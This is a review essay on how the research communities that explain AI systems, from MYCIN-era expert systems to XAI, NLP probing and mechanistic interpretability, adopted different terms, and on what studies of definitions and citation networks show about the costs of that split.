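# How separate vocabularies shaped research on explaining AI systems

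## The research communities and their basic terms

Researchers who work on explaining AI systems try to tell people why a system produced a particular output, or how it works inside. The problem dates from the 1970s, when the builders of medical advice programs had to persuade doctors to accept them. It became more pressing in the 2010s as engineers turned to neural networks, whose inner workings even their makers mostly cannot describe. Several groups of researchers took up the problem at different times and for different audiences, and adopted different words for it: explainable, intelligible, interpretable, transparent, mechanistic. Some researchers believe that this split in vocabulary has held back the field, while others see it as a by-product of deeper divisions.

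### Neural networks and two ways of explaining them

A neural network is a program that consists of layers of very simple units, called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In the image-recognition network that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, took apart, the function turns negative sums into zero. Leaving out some detail, a neuron there computes

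a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that input. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of such numbers across a layer.

A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design this procedure but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. This opacity is odd because anyone with the network's files can print every weight and activation and still have no idea why it classified a photograph as a dog.

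Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For a network that rates film reviews as positive or negative, the crudest method is to delete one word, run the network again and record how much the rating changes. Other methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly. For images, the result is usually a heat map laid over the picture, called a saliency map.

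A probe is a small, separate classifier trained on a model's activations. To test whether a language model keeps track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, stores the activations, and trains the probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from them alone. High accuracy suggests that the activations contain this information. Giulianelli and colleagues did this in 2018, then used the classifier's mistakes to adjust the activations towards the right answer, which improved the language model's own results.

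That study won the best paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, a meeting on the inner workings of language models. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, by the workshop's organisers Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), lists four names then in use for the technique: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding. It also warns that the probe itself may be doing the learning, because Zhang and Bowman had found that probes could reach quite high accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

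An attribution score explains one output for one input, whereas a probe concerns something the model does across many inputs. Sharkey and colleagues express the difference as two questions: "Why did my model make this particular decision?" and "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" Someone refused a loan wants an answer to the first, while an engineer worried about how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions needs an answer to the second. Terms varied even for an account of one decision, which some authors at the 2018 workshop called "prediction interpretability" and others called "local introspection".

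Explanation methods also differ in whether they look inside the model. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) separates explanations in terms of a model's inner workings ("transparency") from those derived after the fact ("post-hoc"). This distinction is independent of the other one. LIME, a popular attribution tool, explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near that input, without looking inside the network. Other tools trace the same decision back through the layers. Both can produce a heat map, so a user could easily mistake one for the other.

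### Who studies explanation, and for whom

| Community | Starting point | Main audience | Usual words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-system explanation | Medical advisers of the 1970s | Doctors, system builders | explanation, reasoning trace |
| Human-computer interaction (HCI) | Work on sensing systems around 2001 | Everyday users | intelligible, scrutable |
| Explainable AI (XAI) | US defence programme announced in 2016 | People who act on an AI system's advice | explainable |
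| NLP interpretability | Studies from 2016, workshop in 2018 | Researchers on language | analysis, probing |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Circuits articles of 2020 | At first vision researchers, later AI safety researchers | circuit, feature, reverse engineering |
| Legal scholarship | EU data protection law of 2016 | Regulators, people subject to decisions | right to explanation, accountability |

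An expert system held a specialist's knowledge as a set of if-then rules. MYCIN, the best-known example, advised doctors on drugs for blood infections and meningitis. A doctor could ask how it had reached a conclusion, and it would list the rules it had used. Its developers wanted people to accept the program, and Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept one that can explain its actions. But Preece and colleagues recall that developers found these rule traces hard to follow and end users found them largely unintelligible, because the program did not reason the way a human specialist would. Researchers then rebuilt the rule bases to resemble human expertise more closely. By then the boom in expert systems was nearly over, and few people adopted the better methods.

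The label "explainable AI" goes back to this tradition. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) used the label and its abbreviation, XAI, for a feature of a US Army training game. After a mission, the player could click on a computer-controlled soldier and choose questions about what the soldier's platoon was doing. Van Lent and his colleagues named MYCIN among the systems that had motivated their work.

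In HCI, the problem arose with "context-aware" systems, which researchers were building by around 2000. These systems used sensors to guess what people wanted from their location, movement or speech, and then acted on the guess. In 2001, Bellotti and Edwards objected in *Intelligibility and Accountability* that such guesses would often be wrong and that people had to be able to step in. Their example was a thermostat, which shows the temperature it is set to reach, so a person in a hot room can work out that the air conditioner has broken. If the thermostat were hidden, the system might run just as well, but nobody could tell what had gone wrong when it failed. Bellotti and Edwards used "intelligible" for systems that can represent to their users "what they know, how they know it, and what they are ...". Later HCI researchers built interfaces that answered "why", "why not" and "what if" questions.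 They published at CHI, the field's main conference, and at meetings on ubiquitous computing and intelligent interfaces, and they strongly emphasized trials with real users.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made explainable AI (XAI) the name of a field. It announced its XAI programme in 2016 and launched it in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and one studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency deliberately chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and wanted to draw on psychology. The intended user was someone like an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to follow up an alert, so Gunning and Aha insisted on testing explanations in experiments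 with people. Machine-learning researchers who were mainly interested in the networks themselves tended to say "interpretability".

The new programme drew on earlier research. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), from the programme's psychology team, reviewed the old expert systems at length in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, treating them as the first generation of explainable AI. At least one member of the team, William Clancey, brought direct knowledge of that generation, having worked on MYCIN's explanations some four decades earlier. He lists his later contributions on his page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

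Natural-language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Older NLP systems explicitly used linguistic concepts such as parts of speech. Neural networks did not, and much of the new analysis tested whether they had learned the same concepts on their own, as Belinkov and Glass explain in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018). This was a linguist's question and had little to do with helping users make decisions. Even so, the BlackboxNLP workshop of October 2018 drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups, and by 2020 the field's main conference had a track for this kind of analysis.

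Mechanistic interpretability began with research on networks that process images. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the first of the Circuits articles in the online journal Distill. They proposed to study a network the way a biologist studies cells, neuron by neuron and weight by weight. They used "circuit" to mean a small part of a network, made up of a set of features, often single neurons, and the weights between them. They examined a group of neurons that detect curves, each at a different orientation. They traced how the network builds these detectors from simpler detectors for lines and curves in earlier layers, and then set weights by hand that performed much the same function.

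According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set this work apart from saliency maps, which dominated computer vision and were drawing growing criticism. The Circuits researchers then moved to Anthropic and, in 2021, began studying language models, where the NLP community was already pursuing similar aims. The newcomers were largely from outside NLP, and many had joined because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs, internet forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Charities linked to the effective altruism movement gave millions in grants. The term has since acquired at least four meanings.

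Lawyers came to the subject through the regulation of automated decisions. In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that a machine makes about a person without human involvement. Goodman and Flaxman argued the same year that the regulation would create a "right to explanation", and legal scholars have disputed the claim ever since. Computer scientists and lawyers met at workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency, which had begun in 2014. In this setting, an explanation has to help show that a decision was lawful and unbiased, or give an auditor something to check, and even a perfectly accurate account of a network's weights might do neither.

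### What divided vocabularies might have cost

Three separate harms could follow from such a history, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Researchers duplicate work when they develop a method that another group has already published under a different name. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect social media posts in which NLP researchers accuse mechanistic researchers of reinventing probing and rediscovering known results. Such complaints prove little. A convincing case would show that the two methods perform the same calculation for the same purpose and that the later authors did not know of the earlier work. A missing citation is only weak evidence that they did not know of it, since people also leave out papers they have read.

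Another harm is that evaluations cannot be compared. Olah and colleagues thought that, as of 2020, interpretability researchers did not agree on how to judge results. Those from deep learning wanted a benchmark, and those from HCI wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, by which anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Researchers can test for this harm by applying several measures to the same explanations and checking whether the measures agree on which are best. Disagreement is most harmful when the measures share a name. The obvious candidate is "faithfulness", the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. If one team measures faithfulness and another measures whether analysts make better decisions, their scores should differ whatever vocabulary they use.

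Some results also went unnoticed. Zhang and Bowman's finding about random networks matters to anyone who trains a probe, whatever they call it. Suppose a later group had never heard of it, skipped the comparison with an untrained network, and announced that a model "knows" grammar. The group would not have duplicated earlier work, but it would have made an error that another community had learned to avoid. Showing that this happened requires a dated warning, later work that ignored it, and ideally a new analysis in which the later conclusion changes.

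Even a solid example of any of these would leave the cause open. Preece and colleagues blame the lack of agreed terms on distinct communities with different motives. On that view, researchers first had separate conferences, funders and goals, and separate vocabularies developed as a result. In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (2018), Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues found in citation data that newer machine-learning work had weak ties to older research on explanation. They offered three possible reasons: the old methods were obsolete, the new problems were different, or the newcomers had neglected the past. Only neglect is clearly a loss, and researchers can neglect work even when they understand its vocabulary.

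The origins of the words support this rival explanation. DARPA chose "explainable" to express an aim it already had, and Olah coined "mechanistic" for a method already in use. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that NLP researchers later adopted the mechanistic label as it attracted jobs, grants and students. They also describe barriers unrelated to terminology. Many NLP researchers did not know the forums existed. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. A rule about preprints also deterred mechanistic researchers from NLP venues.

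Probing had four names in 2018, and Alishahi and colleagues could still list them together as names for one technique, because the people using them went to the same meetings. Synonyms seem to cause little trouble among researchers who share a venue, but they may cause more for an outsider with a search engine. To assemble their literature, Abdul and colleagues searched for variations on eight terms, from "intelligible" to "glass box". A search for "explainable" alone would have missed a good deal of it. They also had to discard papers in which "transparency" meant something unrelated, such as hiding where a networked resource is located.

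The most informative cases are therefore those where two groups differ in vocabulary or venue, but not both. When such groups overlook each other's work, the cause is separation if they use the same term at different conferences, and vocabulary if they use different terms at the same conference. In most of the history the two causes are hard to distinguish, because groups that met separately usually used different terms as well.

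## What studies of definitions found

Since at least 2016, researchers have studied how the field's papers use the words "interpretability" and "explainability", and more recently "mechanistic". They found plenty of disagreement about what the words mean. Most of these researchers then proposed new definitions to resolve it, but those definitions also differ from one another.

### Lipton's charge

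By 2016, machine-learning papers regularly described models as "interpretable" without saying what that meant. After reading the literature, Lipton (2016) concluded in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the term was ill-defined and that claims relying on it had a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton rejected the other explanation considered in the paper, that everyone agreed on a definition but nobody had managed to write it down.

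Part of the trouble was that authors wanted interpretability for different reasons. Lipton found five: trust, clues about cause and effect, confidence that a model would work under new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. For example, a model built by Caruana and colleagues predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was correct for past patients, because doctors had treated the asthmatics more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatics would be less likely to receive it. An accuracy score would not reveal this problem, so a doctor might well ask for an interpretation. A patient contesting a decision needs something different, so a method that helps the doctor may be useless to the patient.

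Lipton then sorted the properties that authors had in mind into transparency and post-hoc explanation, the same division that Preece and colleagues drew two years later. He described three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, which mathematicians can prove will reach a single solution for some kinds of model.

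These distinctions undermine the claim, common among researchers at the time, that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Mathematicians understand its training well, so it has more algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with a huge number of inputs is harder to work through by hand than a small neural network. Its weights can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The human brain has none of the three kinds of transparency, yet people call human decision-makers interpretable because they can give reasons.

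This is probably the best evidence that the vagueness matters, because Lipton showed that the truth of a claim people were making depends on which meaning they intended.

### Explainability and interpretability

Some researchers distinguish between "interpretable" and "explainable" models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, used "interpretable" only for models that people can understand as built, and "explainable" for black boxes that somebody tries to explain afterwards. Rudin considered even the word "explanation" misleading for black boxes, since the account may not match what the model computes. Rudin used the distinction to argue that people should stop using black boxes for important decisions. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, machine-learning researchers have since largely rejected Rudin's case against explaining black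 boxes, partly because models built to be understood often perform worse. In doing so, they also dropped the distinction between the two words.

Others draw the line differently, and two recent reviews contradict each other, so someone who learned the terms from one would misread the other. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023), a review of how explanations affect people who make decisions with AI, concluded that interpretability answers "why?" and explainability answers "how?". *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, has them the other way around.

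The two papers swap the labels, but the ideas are nearly the same. In both, the "why" question is about a system's outputs and the "how" question is about its internal workings. Neither paper is entirely consistent. Just before giving the "how" definition, Rogha cites Gilpin and colleagues, for whom an explanation answers a "why" question. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe "interpretable AI" as models so transparent that they need no post-hoc analysis, but then classify mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc approach.

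Broader reviews of the literature also found inconsistent definitions. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) listed 17 words that authors use more or less interchangeably, from "observability" to "sensemaking". Some definitions were circular, such as the one that calls something explainable when we can interpret it. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) reviewed 58 papers, mostly surveys, and quoted three different ways of distinguishing explainability from interpretability. It listed 23 of the 58 as calling for "more formalism", more than twice as many as for any other challenge, although that heading also covers evaluation measures. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) found that authors still held three positions. Some think explainability requires interpretability, some think explainable models are always interpretable but interpretable models are not always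 explainable, and some treat the words as synonyms.

All of these authors offered definitions of their own, as did Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*.

| Source | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Accounting afterwards for a black box | Being understandable as built |
| Rogha | How the model works inside | Why an input led to an output |
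| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Why the system gave an output | How the system works inside |
| Saeed and Omlin | Giving an audience insights that meet a need | How far those insights make sense to that audience |
| Sokol and Flach | Insights that lead to understanding | One of nine properties that let a system convey information |
| Graziani and colleagues | Indicating which features or concepts a model used | Being translatable into human language without loss of validity |
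| Zhong | Capacity to construct and communicate an account | How far an observer can draw understanding from something |

The definitions in the table converge a little. Saeed and Omlin, like Zhong, use "explainability" for offering an account and "interpretability" for making sense of it. Sokol and Flach also care most about whether the audience understands, but they make this a requirement of "explainability". They illustrate it with decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions. A drawing of a small tree is transparent and also explains the model, at least to someone who knows how to read it. A drawing of a very large tree is still transparent, but it doesn't explain the model because most people can't follow it.

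The choice of definition affects what evidence researchers need. Under Sokol and Flach's definition, researchers find out whether an explanation works by questioning the people who received it to test their understanding. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define interpretability only as knowing how a system works inside, which a researcher could demonstrate without involving users.

It is much harder to say how common each usage is. Graziani and colleagues name six papers that equate the two words and eight that separate them, and infer that separating them is more popular. But they did not draw these papers at random, so the counts confirm the disagreement but can't measure its size. Their sorting is also questionable. Their introduction cites Lipton as using the words interchangeably, while their literature review puts Lipton among those who clearly distinguish them. Both readings are defensible,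 since Lipton treats post-hoc explanation as one kind of interpretability. Zhong explicitly declines to infer prevalence from a hand-picked set of papers.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

"Mechanistic" has a shorter history and a stranger problem, because it can describe either a piece of research or the people who did it. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

- Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, linking its inputs to its outputs.
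- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
- Narrow cultural: any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- Broad cultural: all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Some work fits all four definitions. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", components of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern. Given the text ABABA, one component finds an earlier A, another picks up what came after it, and the model predicts B. This is a causal account of something inside the network, and it came from the mechanistic community. But it would fail an even stricter definition that some researchers now favour, which requires the complete causal path from input to output, because induction heads don't explain how the model recognises that the text repeats in pairs.

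ROME, a method for editing language models, fits the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic" but not the narrow cultural one. It relies on activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes. In a popular 2022 guide, the mechanistic researcher Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper, but classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic. He avoided a strict technical definition and said that the field "feels distinct", pointing to its culture and research taste.

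Some work that people call mechanistic also falls outside the narrow technical meaning of the term. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Sparse autoencoders became popular in the mechanistic community after Anthropic published promising results in 2023. A paper that only trains one and labels the directions has found correlations. Most people would readily call it mechanistic, but it doesn't meet the narrow technical meaning without a further experiment that changes the activations.

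Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to one community or the other by how its lead authors entered the field, which shows how social the term "mechanistic interpretability" has become. By 2026, its meaning had drifted enough that some researchers had begun to say "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability when they meant the original project of reverse engineering.

### How the word moved from vision to language

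Olah's contrast between "mechanistic" work and saliency maps was useful in 2020, when machine learning was still largely about images. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, over three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any computational-linguistics conference.

The contrast meant much less once the community turned to language models. NLP researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency methods. They mainly used probes, studied individual neurons and looked at attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on each part of the text. They had sometimes called a model's internal algorithms "mechanisms". Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore regard mechanistic work on language as a direct continuation of earlier NLP research. Mechanistic researchers later adopted gradient-based attribution, although their name was meant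 to distinguish their work from those methods.

Mechanistic researchers drew complaints once they began publishing at academic conferences. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, objected that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability may be part of the cause. They start their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who followed one would miss the earlier work even if everyone had used the same words.

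Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from NLP interpretability, and Wiegreffe co-wrote one of the better-known papers in its debate about attention, so they are describing the dispute from one side. They consult people from the other side, including Olah and Nanda, and credit the mechanistic community with making the field popular. But the posts they quote are complaints, and they did not count how many mechanistic papers cited NLP work properly.

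Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give a more positive account of the clash, in which mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight, and a productive dialogue eventually followed. Their account is weak independent confirmation because it draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe for the history and changes some of it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that both communities share the goal of AI safety, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute that concern to many mechanistic researchers and describe the common ground as curiosity, social responsibility and a wish for better tools. The two papers also disagree on whether academics have adopted the word "mechanistic".

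Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the many meanings of "mechanistic" to the divide between the two research communities. They compare it with other disputed terms, such as "feature", which can mean an attribute of the input data or a concept that a network has learned. Researchers usually settle such disagreements by arguing in shared venues, but that didn't happen with "mechanistic", and NLP researchers adopted the label while the two groups stayed apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe blame the duplicated work on this division, which they say the shared word hid.

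### Shared definitions, or none

Many researchers want the field to agree on its terms, and Graziani and colleagues made one of the more serious attempts to bring this about. In April 2021 they held an online meeting with 18 invited experts, then compared terms across eight fields, including law, sociology, machine learning and healthcare. They illustrate the problem by asking how transparent a car is. An engineer thinks of how the pistons drive the engine, while a legislator thinks of whether the driver knows how to start, stop and steer.

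Graziani and colleagues borrowed their solution from mathematical logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another theory in which all its theorems still hold. By analogy, an AI system is interpretable if someone can translate its workings and outcomes into human language "without affecting the validity of the system". This definition covers both the "how" and the "why" of the earlier dispute. Most explanations of neural networks are approximations, which don't meet such a strict definition, so Graziani and colleagues relax it to include them. Their taxonomy then lists separate meanings for particular fields, including EU law. It works better as a dictionary for translating between disciplines than as a single standard, and they say they don't want to impose one taxonomy over another.

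Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) make a bolder proposal in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto of 27 open problems. They ask the field to define its terms "once and for all", starting from a survey of how people already use them. They warn that inventing new usages is more likely to add to the confusion, which is a fair criticism of much of the literature. They also propose a shared glossary that editors would update periodically, so the definitions may never be final. At a minimum, they want authors to always state what they mean. This would take little effort, and it would have kept anyone who read the definitions from being misled by the contradiction between Rogha's paper and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's.

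Official bodies face the same choice of words. Longo and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards agency, lists "explainable and interpretable" together as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its risk management framework. Companies can learn from that heading that both qualities matter, but not how they differ.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks this effort is misdirected. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a proposed formal definition captures them. She also argues that in many cases people want interpretability only as a means to another goal, such as showing that a decision was justified or that a system does not discriminate, and that they should pursue that goal directly. Treating interpretability as the problem itself, rather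 than as one possible solution, may lead people to overlook other solutions. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination could compare a system's decisions across groups without looking inside it.

Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. In a summary with the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pedeferri (2021) illustrates this with someone who is asked why they gave an answer and describes their neurons firing. The description could be true and still give no reason to accept the answer.

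Krishnan's argument is persuasive for many of the goals on Lipton's list, but some of those goals are also vague. Lipton spent several paragraphs on what "trust" might mean. And for some researchers, understanding is the goal. A linguist who wants to know whether a network has learned grammar can't replace that question with one about discrimination. Krishnan, as quoted by Pedeferri, stops short of a "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts", and Pedeferri thinks that people must first agree on what they mean by an explanation. Fleisher, a philosopher at Georgetown University, also wants to keep the concepts and proposes to unify them around understanding, which philosophers of science have studied at length. Fleisher's focus on understanding is close to Sokol and Flach's position.

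### Effects on research practice

Researchers who criticize the terminology tend to be cautious in their claims about the harm it does. Longo and colleagues write that unclear terms "can hinder" progress, and Graziani and colleagues that shifting meanings "may inhibit" collaboration. Neither group identifies a project that went wrong as a result. Longo and colleagues also give a competing explanation for why disciplines fail to work together, which is that researchers can barely keep up with the papers in their own field.

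Reading definitions can't show whether ambiguous terms changed research, because a definition in a paper's introduction may not have guided the experiments that follow. A researcher who defines interpretability badly, or not at all, can still compute the same attribution scores. To show that ambiguity made a difference, we would need to know what the researcher would have done with clearer terms, and researchers rarely include that in published papers.

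The closest thing to a documented case is the dispute that began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a language model's output. Saphra and Wiegreffe say a core part of it was disagreement over whether an explanation must be faithful by definition. Later papers separated faithful explanations from merely plausible ones, meaning those that people find acceptable. So an ambiguous word did take up researchers' time, but they also disagreed about experiments. They all published at NLP conferences, so separate communities can't have been the cause.

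Terminology also affects what a literature search finds. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for papers on mechanistic interpretability, they missed relevant work that didn't use the term and found irrelevant work from biology and physics, where "mechanistic" is a common word. Their search of one large database found 960 publications on interpretable machine learning in 2024, but only 23 for mechanistic interpretability combined with machine learning. They attribute the gaps partly to naming, which better terminology would fix, and partly to the habit of publishing on blogs and forums, which such databases don't cover.

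The vocabulary for particular methods seems much more consistent. Longo and colleagues, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, and Zhong treat the broad terms differently, but all three papers describe LIME as an attribution method. If that pattern is general, the confusion is mostly about what to call the field and its aims, and an engineer who needs an attribution score could use any of these papers without first deciding what "interpretability" means.

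## What citation and co-authorship networks show

A paper's reference list is an imperfect record of the work its authors used. In a citation network, each paper is a point and each citation is a link, while in a co-authorship network a link usually joins two people who have written a paper together. Researchers can use these networks to check whether two groups draw on each other's work, which is hard to tell from definitions or complaints on social media. Since 2018, several teams have done this for parts of the literature on explaining AI. They found groups that seldom cite each other, but also found that NLP interpretability is well connected to the rest of NLP.

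### Old and new work on explanation

Abdul and colleagues assembled the earliest of these networks around the start of 2018. They began with 104 papers they considered formative and 261 they found by keyword. Removing the irrelevant ones left a core of 289. They then used Google Scholar to find 12,412 papers that cited the core, and drew the network with a layout program that placed core papers close together when many later papers cited both. The team marked out 28 clusters by eye and compared them with the groups that an algorithm found.

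The algorithm looks for the division of the network with the highest modularity. In its basic form, modularity is the share of links that fall inside the groups, minus the share expected if the links were rewired at random. A score near zero means the groups are no more separate than they would be by chance, and the maximum is 1. This network scored 0.707, which would normally indicate strongly separated groups. However, the links here run from the citing papers to the core, so a paper that cites only one core paper can't connect two clusters. Every such paper raises the score, whether or not the field is divided.

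The positions of the clusters show that newer machine-learning work had weak ties to research on explaining expert systems, with a similar gap between machine learning and HCI research on intelligible interfaces. The split from expert-system research seems to have been fairly recent. Machine-learning researchers built tools for explaining classifiers in the mid-2000s, and those tools lay closer to the expert-system cluster than to the newer machine-learning one.

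One isolated cluster, on "rule extraction", may well have been overlooked. Since the 1990s, its researchers have been turning trained neural networks into if-then rules that a person can read, which is much the same aim as XAI's. They were still publishing in 2016, by then on deep networks, but their work remained separate from the new research. Abdul and colleagues recommended returning to such topics for methods that might suit current problems, but didn't test whether any of the old methods would work, so the newer researchers may have had good reason to ignore them.

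Other groups did exchange ideas. Explanations that answer "why" questions came from tools for programmers, and researchers on intelligent interfaces and on sensing systems both adopted them. Both groups tested their products on real users, whereas researchers on fairness and interpretable machine learning mostly used standard datasets. Different aims and methods could therefore explain the gap between the two camps at least as well as different vocabularies.

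Abdul and colleagues noticed that researchers on algorithmic fairness and those on interaction design used different vocabularies, even though some of them published at the same venues. This comparison comes close to separating the effect of vocabulary from the effect of venue, but the two groups also worked on different problems. The fairness researchers studied large effects on society, while the interaction design researchers studied whether people could learn to use an unfamiliar interface.

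The team judged closeness largely from the drawing and did not report how many papers cited both machine-learning and expert-system research, so it is hard to say how weak the connections were. The analysis also dates from when DARPA's programme was less than a year old, before many of the papers that would now define XAI existed.

### Which disciplines cite which

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) sorts 5,199 XAI papers from before the end of 2022 by discipline and compares how often computer scientists cite each discipline with how often it cites them. Computer scientists writing about explanation cite psychologists more often than psychologists cite them. The reverse is true of medicine, as one would expect if medical researchers mostly apply methods that computer scientists invented.

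These comparisons show which field borrows more from the other, but not how much it borrows. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, examined the references of 97 papers that tested explanations on people, the kind of paper a reader would most expect to cite psychology. The papers often cited European data protection law and attribution methods such as LIME, but only a few of their references concerned human cognition. So even if computer scientists borrow more from psychology than psychologists borrow from them, they may still borrow very little.

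A single article, *Accountable Algorithms*, received 44.4% of computer scientists' citations to law, whereas the psychology papers they cited most each received only 1.0% of their citations to psychology. But Jacovi's published percentages fit a total of only about 54 citations to law, of which 24 would have gone to *Accountable Algorithms* and one each to three other articles in the top ten. This small total is probably a more important finding than the concentration, which may not mean that computer scientists know legal scholarship through one article.

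Even that total depends on how Semantic Scholar, the academic search engine that supplied the data, assigned papers to disciplines. Goodman and Flaxman's article on the "right to explanation" appears in Jacovi's list of leading mathematics papers but not in the law list, where articles with a single citation made the top ten. Two of the ten psychology papers that computer scientists cited most are about attribution methods for neural networks. The data therefore probably undercount citations to law and overcount citations to psychology.

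Jacovi also found that a growing share of XAI papers had authors from more than one discipline, and reported that the field had converged on common keywords in recent years. The shared words may have helped people find each other. But growth in medical uses of AI would also bring doctors and computer scientists together, whatever they called the subject. Jacovi's collection can't show whether the shared words helped, because most of its papers were included for using the common keywords.

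### Silos and knowledge gaps

In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) started from Jacovi's collection and tried to reduce its dependence on keywords. Much early work on explanation predates the term XAI, so they added every paper with a citation link to more than one paper in the collection. Their network contains 20,604 papers, the oldest from 1889, and 306,668 citations.

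They then used an algorithm that finds groups of papers that cite one another more than expected by chance. A paper can belong to several groups. They ran the algorithm on the network as it stood at the end of each year and matched each year's groups to earlier ones by their shared papers. This produced 435 research areas, 163 of which had dissolved by 2023. The areas had between 3 and 320 papers, with a median of 50. Two areas can have the same topic and still be separate, because the algorithm groups papers by their citations rather than their wording.

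To measure the contact between two areas, Cunningham and Greene divided the number of citations between them by the number that could exist:

interaction probability = citations between A and B ÷ (papers in A × papers in B)

Suppose one area has 50 papers and the other has 40. They form 2,000 possible pairs, so 40 citations give a score of 2%. A fifth of the papers in the first area would produce this score if each cited a tenth of the papers in the second.

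The measure gives large areas lower scores, because authors cite a limited number of papers however many are available. If each of the 50 papers cites one paper from the other area, the score is 2.5% when that area has 40 papers but 0.33% when it has 300.

Cunningham and Greene called the areas with the lowest total scores "knowledge silos". The five most isolated in 2023 were feature selection, predicting clicks, soil and water science, diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images, and predicting the course of diseases. The COVID-19 and feature selection areas had 296 and 255 papers, so their size may partly explain their low scores. Each of the five still had links to at least 62 other areas.

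Two of these silos show some evidence of harm. Roberts and colleagues reviewed the systems for diagnosing COVID-19 from images and found none fit for clinical use, because of flaws in how their developers had applied machine learning. Silva and Keller found that when input variables are strongly correlated, explanation methods can give results that contradict what atmospheric scientists know about physical processes. Cunningham and Greene present both as examples of what happens when knowledge doesn't spread. They may be right, but they didn't check whether well-connected areas had fewer such problems, and many of the COVID-19 researchers were working in a hurry. Neither example involves confusion over terms.

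Cunningham and Greene also measured how much recent areas draw on older ones. They treated long-lived areas that linked many others between 2000 and 2010 as the field's foundations. These were mainly in computer science, statistics and psychology. Papers in recent areas cited these foundations only to a limited extent, which varied even between areas with similar topics. For example, papers on hate speech and gender bias cited the methodological foundations less than other papers on fairness did.

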